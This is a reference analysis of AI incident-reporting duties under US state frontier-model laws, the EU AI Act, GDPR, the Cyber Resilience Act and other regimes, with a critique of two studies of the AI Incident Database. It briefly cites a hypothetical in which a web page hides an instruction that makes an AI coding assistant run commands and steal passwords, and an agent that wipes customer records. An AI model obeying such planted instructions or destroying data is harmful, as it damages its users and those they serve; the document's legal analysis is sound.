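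California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has happened or know enough to reasonably believe it has. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a limit of 72 hours from reasonable belief. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

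If the developer in the ventilator example learned of the death at 9 am on Monday 1 February 2027, it would have to report to New York and Illinois by 9 am on Thursday 4 February and to California by Tuesday 16 February. If the agent was still loose in other hospitals, it would have to warn an authority by the morning of Tuesday 2 February.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. California and New York also require the developer to state whether the incident involved its internal use of the model, and Illinois has to include that question in its reporting system. None of the laws requires the developer to explain the cause, count the people affected or say what it has fixed. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, calls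 for the root cause and regular updates.

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will run the RAISE Act can later make rules requiring further information after an incident. California's agencies have less discretion. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but SB 53 does not require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

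All frontier developers have a duty to report under these laws, but only large ones can be fined for ignoring it. California can seek up to $1 million for each failure to report, while New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most companies that can afford to train a frontier model exceed that threshold, but a well-funded start-up with few customers might not.

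Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. These summaries could reveal danger before anyone is hurt. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to skip assessments, or do them less thoroughly, if the law requires it to share the results but sets no minimum standard for the work.

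The public will see almost none of the information in these reports, because they are exempt from public-records laws. Each state may still share them with other government bodies. The states must also produce annual summaries, but these will contain only anonymous, combined information about incidents. California's begin in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Until these summaries appear, outsiders have no official figures for judging whether developers are complying.

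### Start dates and federal attempts to override the states

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so only California's reporting duty is in force in December 2026. Large developers in Illinois will have to report critical safety incidents from 2027, but they have until 2028 to publish a safety framework describing how they identify and respond to such incidents.

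No federal statute overrides the three laws, though President Trump's administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these attempts. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state laws.

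Congress can override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set national rules on incident reporting, audits and transparency for frontier developers, and bar states from adding new obligations in those three areas. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

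In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so that states could keep stricter ones. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes her version more likely to be the starting point. A federal law would not necessarily weaken reporting. All three state laws let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if the state has accepted it as at least roughly equivalent.

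### Crashes of automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. Its Standing General Order applies to the manufacturers and operators it names, and covers both driverless cars and systems that assist a human driver. Companies must report a crash only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. Under the June 2025 version of the order, they have five days to report a serious crash, such as one in which somebody dies or goes to hospital. They report minor crashes of driverless cars monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000.

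The order gives a robotaxi's operator five days to report a crash in which the car hits a cyclist who then needs hospital treatment. It doesn't require a report if the car stops across a narrow street and delays an ambulance for ten minutes, even if the patient dies, because the car has not hit anything. A state that licenses robotaxis may have its own rule for such cases.

Another federal duty covers some failures that cause no crash. A vehicle manufacturer that determines that its product has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and recall the product. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The duty applies to defects rather than single events, and a company may take months to decide that a series of odd manoeuvres amounts to a defect.

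The crash order makes much more information public than the state laws on frontier models do. NHTSA publishes data from the reports, although companies can keep some details confidential. Anyone can therefore look up a particular company's robotaxi crashes, which is not possible for critical safety incidents under the state laws.

### Injuries from medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if its medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. In the EU, manufacturers must report incidents to national authorities within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death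 or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health.

The US and EU medical device rules both cover some near misses. An American manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The EU definition of a serious incident includes events that "might have led" to such harm. So if a scan-reading tool crashes during an emergency and a doctor reads the scan in time, the manufacturer may have to report the crash even though the patient is fine. The EU AI Act's reporting rule would not cover that case.

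These rules are harder to apply to an AI system that simply gives a wrong answer. Suppose the tool's documentation says it finds 95% of brain bleeds. When it misses one, it is still performing as its maker promised, so the maker can argue that nothing malfunctioned. If a radiologist catches the error, there may be nothing to report. A regulator would learn of a drop in that rate to 85% only if somebody compared enough scans to notice it.

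Medical device reporting duties cover failures like that of the surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke, a case in the AI Incident Database. They do not cover another case in the database, in which ChatGPT discouraged a Florida pastor from seeking care. The harm was medical, but a general chatbot that its maker does not sell for diagnosis or treatment is not normally a medical device.

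### Leaks and losses of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to report a personal-data breach to its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. The duty falls on whoever decides why and how to use the data, which is often the company that uses an AI system, not the one that built it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to limit reports to high-risk breaches and extend the deadline to 96 hours.

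A breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. It doesn't require an attacker. If a clinic's AI assistant emails one patient's file to another patient, the clinic will probably have to report it. The same could be true if an agent wipes a company's only copy of its customer records.

The GDPR's duty to report data breaches does not cover false statements about people. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The answer may have broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate, but nobody had lost or leaked any data, so there was no breach to report.

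### Exploited security holes

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

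The manufacturer files each report once, through a single EU platform. The report goes to the computer security team of the country where the company has its main base, and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale. This is more practical than the American arrangement, in which a frontier developer may have to report one incident to three states under two deadlines.

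If criminals steal passwords by hiding an instruction in a web page that makes an AI coding assistant run commands on its user's computer, the Act requires the assistant's maker to send a warning within a day. The maker can fix the flaw without reporting it if a researcher finds it first and nobody exploits it. The Act also doesn't cover harm from a product whose security is intact, such as when a scammer uses a voice cloner that works as its maker intended.

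The reporting duty covers products already on the market before it began, whereas the EU AI Act exempts most existing high-risk systems. The maker of an old AI product may therefore have to report a security hole within 24 hours but have no duty under Article 73 to report that the product discriminates.

### What China and South Korea require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against anyone who uses the service for illegal activities, and report them. The measures set no deadline in days.

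China's reporting duty covers deliberate misuse, which the American state laws and the EU AI Act mostly do not. If a provider discovered that a user in Shanghai had created fake videos for a fraud, it would have to tell the authorities. But illegal content in China includes much political speech, so the duty also serves censorship. A country that copied it would need to define the offences far more narrowly.

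Separate Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025 and apply to network operators in general, including many AI services. An operator must report a sufficiently large incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's data, within four hours, or one hour if it runs critical infrastructure. The rules cover incidents caused by software faults as well as attacks. An incident in which a chatbot gives one person dangerous advice would fall far below the threshold.

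South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its duties for the largest models use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, as in the three American states. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not set a deadline for reporting an individual incident, so the duty to monitor for failures is clearer than the duty to report each one. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

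### Where the NIST framework fits

In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, which advises organisations to monitor AI systems after deployment, plan for incidents and tell affected people about errors. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not collect incident reports under it.

NIST's guidance can become binding indirectly. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, and to comply with it. California can seek a penalty if a developer commits in its framework to following NIST's advice on communicating incidents and then doesn't follow it, though a developer can avoid that risk by committing to less.

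### The duties side by side

The table includes the EU AI Act for comparison and shows the position in December 2026.

| Regime | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider | National authority or AI Office | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for some other cases | Binds nobody yet |
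| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk | Yes |
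| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 as in California | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 as in California | From 1 January 2027 |
| US automated-vehicle order | Crash with the system on shortly before | Manufacturers and operators named by NHTSA | NHTSA | 5 days if serious, monthly for minor driverless crashes | Yes |
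| US medical-device rules | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if repeated | Manufacturer; hospitals for deaths and injuries | FDA; hospitals report injuries to the manufacturer | 30 days for manufacturers, 5 working days if urgent; 10 working days for hospitals | Yes |
| EU medical-device rules | Event that led or might have led to death or serious harm to health | Manufacturer | National authority | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in graver cases | Yes |
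| GDPR | Personal-data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Organisation that controls the data | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Manufacturer | National computer security team and ENISA | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a notification | Yes |
| China, generative AI measures | Illegal content or illegal use | Provider | Relevant authorities | None in days | Yes |
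| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Large network or data incident | Network operator | Cyberspace and other authorities | 4 hours, or 1 for critical infrastructure | Yes |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No single event; results of risk management | Developer of a very large model | Ministry of Science and ICT | None for individual incidents | Yes, with fines on hold |
| NIST framework | None | Nobody | Nobody | None | Voluntary |

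## How much of the incident record do these duties reach?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many AI incidents fall under a reporting duty. Two projects have compared AIID's entries with legal requirements. The MIT AI Incident Tracker estimates how many entries involve systems that the EU AI Act would treat as high-risk, and a study from May 2026 looks for signs that companies did what the rules require. The first is relevant to coverage gaps and the second to compliance gaps, but both have weaknesses that make their headline figures hard to use. A rough check of AIID's entries from May to July 2026 suggests that reporting duties could cover at most about a third of them, even if every postponed law were already in force.

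### How the MIT tracker sorts incidents

The tracker uses a language model to label the entries in AIID, which number about 1,600 according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version. The model read the news reports on each incident, summarised them, and labelled the cause and the type of risk. It rated the severity of the harm in a separate step, using only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the articles had led it to wrong ratings. It also gave a short reason for each label so that people could trace mistakes.

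One of the labels is a risk level under the EU AI Act. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk, sets the strictest rules for high-risk systems, imposes mostly transparency duties on limited-risk systems, and imposes no duties on minimal-risk systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative currently labels 26% of incidents as high risk and 5% as unacceptable risk. It classes about half of all incidents as intentional, and only 2% as happening before the system was in use.

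An older version of the same page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, put the high-risk share at 35% and the banned share at 3%. Newer incidents may explain part of the drop, since scams and other malicious uses made up 57% of those from 2025, but they probably don't explain all of it. The older page attributed 426 incidents, or 35% of the total, to malicious actors, so it covered about 1,200 incidents, of which roughly 430 were high-risk. The current share works out to about 420 of 1,600. The database grew by a third, but the number of high-risk incidents did not grow. Either almost none of the 400 new incidents involved a high-risk system, or the model relabeled some of the old ones.

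Relabelling would not be surprising, because the EU risk level is the label that language models are worst at assigning. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two people with backgrounds in AI research and eight models each classified the same ten incidents. The test scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random guessing would produce. On the EU risk level, the two people's agreement was only 0.56, and four of the eight models scored below zero against the answers the two people settled on after discussion.

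Of the errors, 43% rated the risk too high and 57% too low. After the team clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, did as well as the human reviewers, but this test used the same ten incidents that the team had used to improve the instructions. The team planned to reclassify the whole database with a better model and the new instructions, and to run a larger test. The initiative advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative.

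### What a risk level can and cannot show

Even perfect labels would not show how many incidents somebody had to report, because the EU risk level describes a system and its use, while the reporting duty depends on what happened. Suppose software that grades school exams breaks down and pupils get their marks a day late. The software is high-risk because its grades affect people's education, but a day's delay is not a serious incident, so Article 73 would not require a report.

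Reporting duties also depend on location. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems on the EU market and requires reports to go to the member state where the incident occurred. Police in Maryland arrested the wrong woman after a facial recognition match. That use of AI would be high-risk in the EU, but no member state was owed a report because the arrest happened in the United States. The 26% also includes systems that will be exempt because they were on sale before the rules applied, and medical devices, whose makers report injuries under other laws.

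If the labels are roughly right, Article 73 covers at most 26% of incidents, and the true share is probably far lower. Other reporting duties can cover incidents outside that 26%. A robotaxi crash can require a report to the American road-safety regulator whatever the robotaxi's EU risk level. The developer of a very large model may have to report a death under Article 55 even though the chatbot involved is not a high-risk system.

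The 5% at the banned level is also easy to misread, because a ban bars companies from selling or using a system but doesn't require them to report incidents. Article 73 requires reports only from providers of high-risk systems. On 2 December 2026, the Act's list of bans grew to include systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. If the tracker applies the longer list, its banned share could rise sharply without anyone having to report more.

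The split between intentional and unintentional incidents may say more about coverage than the EU risk level does. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the tracker's breakdown as of 10 June 2026, when it held 1,498 incidents:

| Type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| Failures and limitations of AI systems | 314 | 21% |
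| Discrimination and toxic content | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% |

Malicious actors and misinformation together account for 51% of the incident record. Most reporting duties are written for product failures or security breaches, and a typical scam involves neither.

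### What the May 2026 study measured

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined whether companies meet their duties when AI systems fail. They started with all 1,365 records then in AIID and kept the 1,123 incidents from 2020 onwards that were relevant to governance after deployment. Excluding malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568. Two more rounds of review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance, leaving a final sample of 480.

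They checked each incident against nine provisions. Two were the EU AI Act's rules on monitoring (Article 72) and reporting (Article 73). Two more were the GDPR's safeguards for fully automated decisions and its duty to report data breaches. The other five came from NIST's voluntary risk framework.

To check compliance, software searched the news reports for keywords and combined them with details such as how the incident had come to light. A report that mentioned a recall or a shutdown, for example, could count as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system. The software then rated each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

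The study found no evidence of Article 72 monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents, and no evidence of an Article 73 report in 82.9% of those it considered serious enough to need one. It judged that the GDPR applied to 219 incidents but could determine compliance in only 17. Companies had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of all incidents, usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. In 47 incidents, or 9.8%, the study found non-compliance with at least two of the three sets of rules.

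Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the study's 480 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought the other 456 to light. The study rated 87.5% of those 24 as at least partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring may be the most useful single step a company can take, and suggest that compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85% if companies adopted it.

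### Why the percentages do not measure compliance

Articles 72 and 73 did not apply to anyone when the study came out, so nobody could have complied with them in these cases. A company that failed to monitor its system did not breach either article.

The study also applies Article 72 too widely. The article covers only high-risk systems, but the 77.1% is a share of all 480 incidents. If the MIT tracker's current share is right, the full set of 1,365 records contained about 355 incidents with high-risk systems. Even if all 355 were in the sample, Article 72 would not have covered the other 125. The study also does not limit the figure to Europe, although it counts the GDPR as applying to fewer than half of the incidents.

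The study also treats a lack of news about a report as evidence that none was filed, but the Act does not require anyone to publish these reports. Suppose a bank in Milan discovers in 2029 that its credit-scoring system rejects applicants from immigrant districts, and the system's provider reports this to the Italian authority on time. If a newspaper then interviews the rejected applicants but never learns of the report, the study's method would find no evidence of reporting, even though the provider had met its legal duty.

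Mumtaz and colleagues say they distinguish missing information from proof of a violation, but they do so more for the GDPR than for the AI Act. They classified 92.2% of the GDPR cases as lacking sufficient evidence, yet rated most incidents non-compliant with Article 72 of the AI Act because they found no evidence of monitoring. Compliance therefore appears far worse for the AI Act than for the GDPR, and much of that difference may come from how the study treated missing information.

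Another GDPR result has a similar flaw. According to the study, 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment, a document that organisations must prepare before certain risky uses of personal data. The other 0.4% is two incidents out of 480, so the figure seems to include the 261 incidents that the study counted as outside the GDPR. Companies rarely publish these assessments, and reporters have little reason to mention them. The assessment requirement is also missing from the study's list of the nine provisions it coded.

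### Why the internal-monitoring result is partly built in

The study found that companies complied with Article 72 far more often in incidents they had detected themselves than in incidents others had detected. But it judged compliance partly by how the incident had come to light, so this difference is partly a result of how it measured compliance.

A statistical test in the study shows that the difference between 87.5% and 5.3% is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the test cannot show whether the difference comes from how companies behave or from how the study scored them. Behavior may explain some of it, since a company has to watch for its own failures to catch them. Even so, the two figures cannot show how much better other companies would do if they started monitoring.

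Mumtaz and colleagues see support for their conclusion in the NIST results, where 95.8% of the internally detected incidents scored well compared with 58.1% of the others. They describe the two frameworks as independent, but the scores probably aren't. They found evidence of continuous monitoring under the NIST framework in 45 incidents (9.4%), and they also rated 45 incidents at least partially compliant with Article 72. Apparently the same evidence counted under both frameworks.

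The study acknowledges two other limits. Twenty-four incidents is a small sample, and companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways. AIID also misses many failures that companies fix quietly, so the 5% that companies detected themselves probably underestimates the share for AI failures in general.

### How the study describes the NIST framework

The study's account of the NIST framework does not match NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which sets out what each part covers.

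| Part | What the study took it to mean | What NIST's text covers |
|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 1 | Ongoing monitoring | Deciding which risks to deal with first, and how |
| MANAGE 2 | Responding to risks | Increasing benefits and reducing harm, including responses to newly found risks and ways to switch systems off |
| MANAGE 3 | Communication and transparency | Risks from other companies' software, data and models |
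| MANAGE 4 | Withdrawing systems | Monitoring after deployment, incident response, withdrawal, and telling affected people about errors |
| GOVERN 4 | Accountability | A workplace culture that considers and communicates risk |

Only the descriptions of MANAGE 2 and MANAGE 4 are partly right. Accountability belongs under GOVERN 2, and both monitoring after deployment and communication about incidents belong under MANAGE 4. The underlying counts may still be useful despite these errors, such as the finding that 57.5% of companies withdrew their systems. But the study is not evidence that companies neglect MANAGE 3, because it did not cover how they handle other companies' software.

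The keyword method can also make companies look better than they are. The study treated words about responsibility and investigation as signs of accountability, so a report that the police were investigating a company might count in the company's favor. Mumtaz and colleagues leave it to future research to compare their automated ratings with expert judgment.

The study still supports the narrower conclusion that news reports about AI failures seldom mention a company monitoring its system or notifying an authority. That makes it hard for the public to hold companies to account, even if the companies are doing both in private.

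Official figures, when they are published, may not settle how much of the incident record these duties reach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most reporting rules in the places it examined name a body to report to but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. It warns against treating the number of reports under such rules as a count of serious incidents.

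### A rough count of 148 recent entries

The study left out malicious misuse and misinformation, which made up about half of the 1,123 incidents that had passed its first screening. Coverage gaps are probably widest in these two categories. The count below includes both. It shows whether any reporting duty could apply to each of the ten groups into which Atherton sorted AIID's 148 new entries from May to July 2026.

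The count is this reference's own illustration, not a legal finding. It relies mostly on the entries' titles and takes the allegations in them as true. It also generously assumes that all the European and American duties are in force, that no system is exempt because of its age, and that each event happened where the relevant law applies. It leaves out China's rule that providers must report illegal uses they discover. As written, that rule could cover many scams, but none of the 27 scam entries describes a fraud in China.

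| Group | Entries | Could a duty apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Rarely | Voice cloners and image generators are not normally high-risk, and they usually worked as intended |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 | Rarely | A system built to influence elections is high-risk, but a general video generator is not |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 | Rarely | A ban creates no reporting duty, although Article 55 might cover images made with a very large model |
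| Other synthetic media and privacy | 12 | Rarely | A fake image of somebody is not a data breach |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | Rarely | Most came from general AI tools and caused none of the harms that trigger a report |
| Chatbot harms | 11 | Sometimes | Article 55 may apply if a very large model contributed to a death or serious harm to health |
| Physical systems | 18 | Sometimes | Rules on vehicle crashes, vehicle defects and medical devices cover some cases |
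| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Sometimes | Rules on data breaches and exploited security holes cover some cases, and Article 55 may cover others |
| Public sector and civil rights | 8 | Sometimes | Article 73 covers some uses in policing and state benefits |
| Economic harms | 5 | Sometimes | Article 73 covers tools for hiring and managing staff |

The first four groups, mostly deception and abuse with synthetic media, make up 76 of the 148 entries, or 51%. Malicious actors and misinformation account for a similar share in the MIT tracker (51%), as do the entries Mumtaz and colleagues removed in their second step (49%). The three counts use different categories and all draw on AIID, so they do not confirm one another. But they suggest that deliberate deception and false information make up about half of this database under all three sets of categories.

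Including the errors in formal records, the groups that a duty would rarely reach total 95 entries (64%). Many of the other 53 (36%) would not require a report either. Of the 11 robotaxi entries, only three describe a collision in which somebody was hit or hurt. Two more might count as crashes: the car that floodwater swept away in San Antonio, and one that caught fire in San Francisco after driving over a firework. In the other six, robotaxis caused problems such as blocking an ambulance, entering closed construction zones or stopping on the wrong side of the road.

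Article 73 could also apply to only some of the economic incidents. It could cover the hiring tools that allegedly scored applicants in secret, and an AI-assisted round of layoffs at Meta that allegedly disproportionately affected employees on protected leave. It would not apply to the software that allegedly helped California petrol stations coordinate their prices, or to the software that allegedly helped a landlord set rents in San Diego. Those cases fall under competition law, which does not require a software company to report itself.

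In the public sector group, the facial recognition software behind two wrongful arrests would be high-risk, but the Commission's draft guidance would require a report only if the interference with people's rights was on a large scale, so a single arrest may not qualify. Failed face checks that reportedly kept people in South Africa from their social grants are closer to qualifying, since systems that decide on state benefits are high-risk. But the provider could argue that its software only confirmed people's identities and did not decide who received a grant.

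The assumption about location matters most. Nine of the 11 chatbot entries involve ChatGPT or GPT-4o, and several of those describe killings or suicides. Only one of the nine events, a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, took place in the EU. The attacker reportedly planned it with ChatGPT's help, and it happened in May 2025, less than three months before Article 55 began to apply. None of the other 52 entries in the last five groups clearly describes an event in the EU, so on the actual facts, the EU's duties would cover very few of these entries. A database that drew more on European newspapers would give a different result.

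### The strike on the school in Minab

One entry in the public sector group shows how a law can exclude even a very serious event. On 28 February 2026, an American air strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven, an AI system the American military uses to find targets, had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

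The EU AI Act would not require a report about Maven because the Act has a military exclusion. The exclusion would also apply if a European army hit a school in Europe while relying on such a system. If a civilian high-risk system had contributed to 157 deaths in Europe and the postponed rules were in force, its provider would have had at most 10 days to report them.

The American state laws on frontier models would probably not require a report either. The deaths far exceed their threshold of 50, but the laws exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and the lawfulness of the strike is disputed. The laws also apply only if a frontier model contributed to the deaths in one of the ways they list, such as by acting without meaningful human oversight. If Petraeus is right about who made the decision, a developer could argue that this condition was not met.

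That leaves the military to investigate itself. An investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and by late October the Pentagon had not published the findings.

AIID has a second entry connected with the strike, grouped under political influence and misinformation. In March, the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly said that a genuine photograph of the graveyard in Minab showed an unrelated disaster. The military exclusion does not cover these chatbots, but their makers probably had no duty to report the error, because a wrong answer about a photograph is not a serious incident.

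## When does discrimination by an AI system have to be reported?

In the EU, the provider of a high-risk AI system will have to report discrimination if the system leads to a breach of fundamental-rights law. The European Commission interprets this as covering only large-scale breaches. American law mostly leaves discrimination by AI systems to the courts. Both approaches depend on someone noticing a pattern, which a single rejected applicant can't do.

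### From a biased decision to a serious incident

The EU AI Act lists four harms that make an event a serious incident, and discrimination normally falls under "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". These rights are in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. EU equality directives turn this prohibition into duties for employers and other businesses. If a CV-ranking tool marks women down and an employer rejects them as a result, the employer has broken equality law and the tool has led to the breach. Once the postponed rules apply, the tool's provider would then have a reason to report.

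The large-scale condition comes from the European Commission's draft guidance, not from the Act. The draft gives three examples of infringements that would meet it:

- a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender
- a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, or people who live in certain neighbourhoods
- a biometric identification system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds

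Each example describes a pattern across many decisions, as do two cases elsewhere in the draft. In one, a water company's software uses a variable that tracks neighbourhood ethnicity to decide which pipes to replace first. In the other, an insurer's tool infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises some customers' premiums.

The Commission reasons that the rights category must be narrow because Article 73 concerns serious incidents. Otherwise, authorities would receive many reports that require no action. This worry is reasonable, since a large employer may reject thousands of applicants a month and some of them will suspect discrimination.

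The wording of the Act still suggests that an infringement of rights need not be serious to be reportable. Lawmakers wrote "serious" before harm to health, disruption of infrastructure and harm to property, but not before infringements of rights. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, does require a "serious" violation of human rights, so there was a precedent for the narrower wording. A serious infringement also need not affect many people. A single death is enough for a report under the Act, and an employer that rejects one woman because of her sex has broken equality law.

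The draft is also inconsistent, because its examples of indirect harm include one person who is refused a loan after a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and brokers, pointed out the conflict in its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). It asked for an objective test of "large scale", like the draft's threshold of 5% of the purchase price for damaged property.

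AFME also wanted to exempt rights infringements from AI Act reporting where the GDPR covers them, because it expects that firms would otherwise have to report the same event twice. This argument is weaker because a credit model that has learned to penalise applicants from a particular postcode involves no data breach, so the GDPR would not require a report.

A numerical threshold is possible in principle. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* points to the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which use figures such as 100,000 affected clients or 10% of users. But it lists the rights category among triggers that nobody can test in practice. A developer would have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what breaches each one, and then find signs of a breach in its own data. The Commission does not seem inclined to use numbers for rights.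 According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), its method for EU-funded AI researchers grades the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numeric scores.

The guidance will not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject the large-scale condition. Until it does, a provider that discovers one discriminatory decision will probably rely on the Commission's reading and not report the decision.

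### Two wrongful arrests

American police have wrongly arrested at least 14 people after false facial recognition matches, according to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The arrests they list date from February 2019 to August 2025, and three took place in Detroit.

One of the 14 is Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma. In late 2019 and early 2020, somebody impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed a security-camera picture to a list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name. The ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* alleges that detectives then compared the photographs by eye and apparently did nothing else to confirm the match, although Williams had never been to Maryland. Officers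 arrested her in June 2021, and she spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. They had run a grainy image through facial recognition, then shown a witness a set of photographs that included Dillon's. His lawsuit, filed in June 2026, alleges that police left important facts out of their warrant application. ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* lists two of them: the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, and a search of licence-plate records had not placed Dillon's car nearby. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but Dillon told Good Morning America that it took nearly a year to clear his record.

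If Williams's arrest had happened in the EU with every rule in force, a single arrest would not have met the large-scale condition. The software's provider could also argue that the software had not malfunctioned, because it is meant to find similar faces and it found one. The provider could also point out that the detectives failed to check her alibi, since the Commission would exclude incidents that result from unexpected errors by users. A deployer would have its own duty to warn the provider, but the deployer in this case was an unidentified person on an email list.

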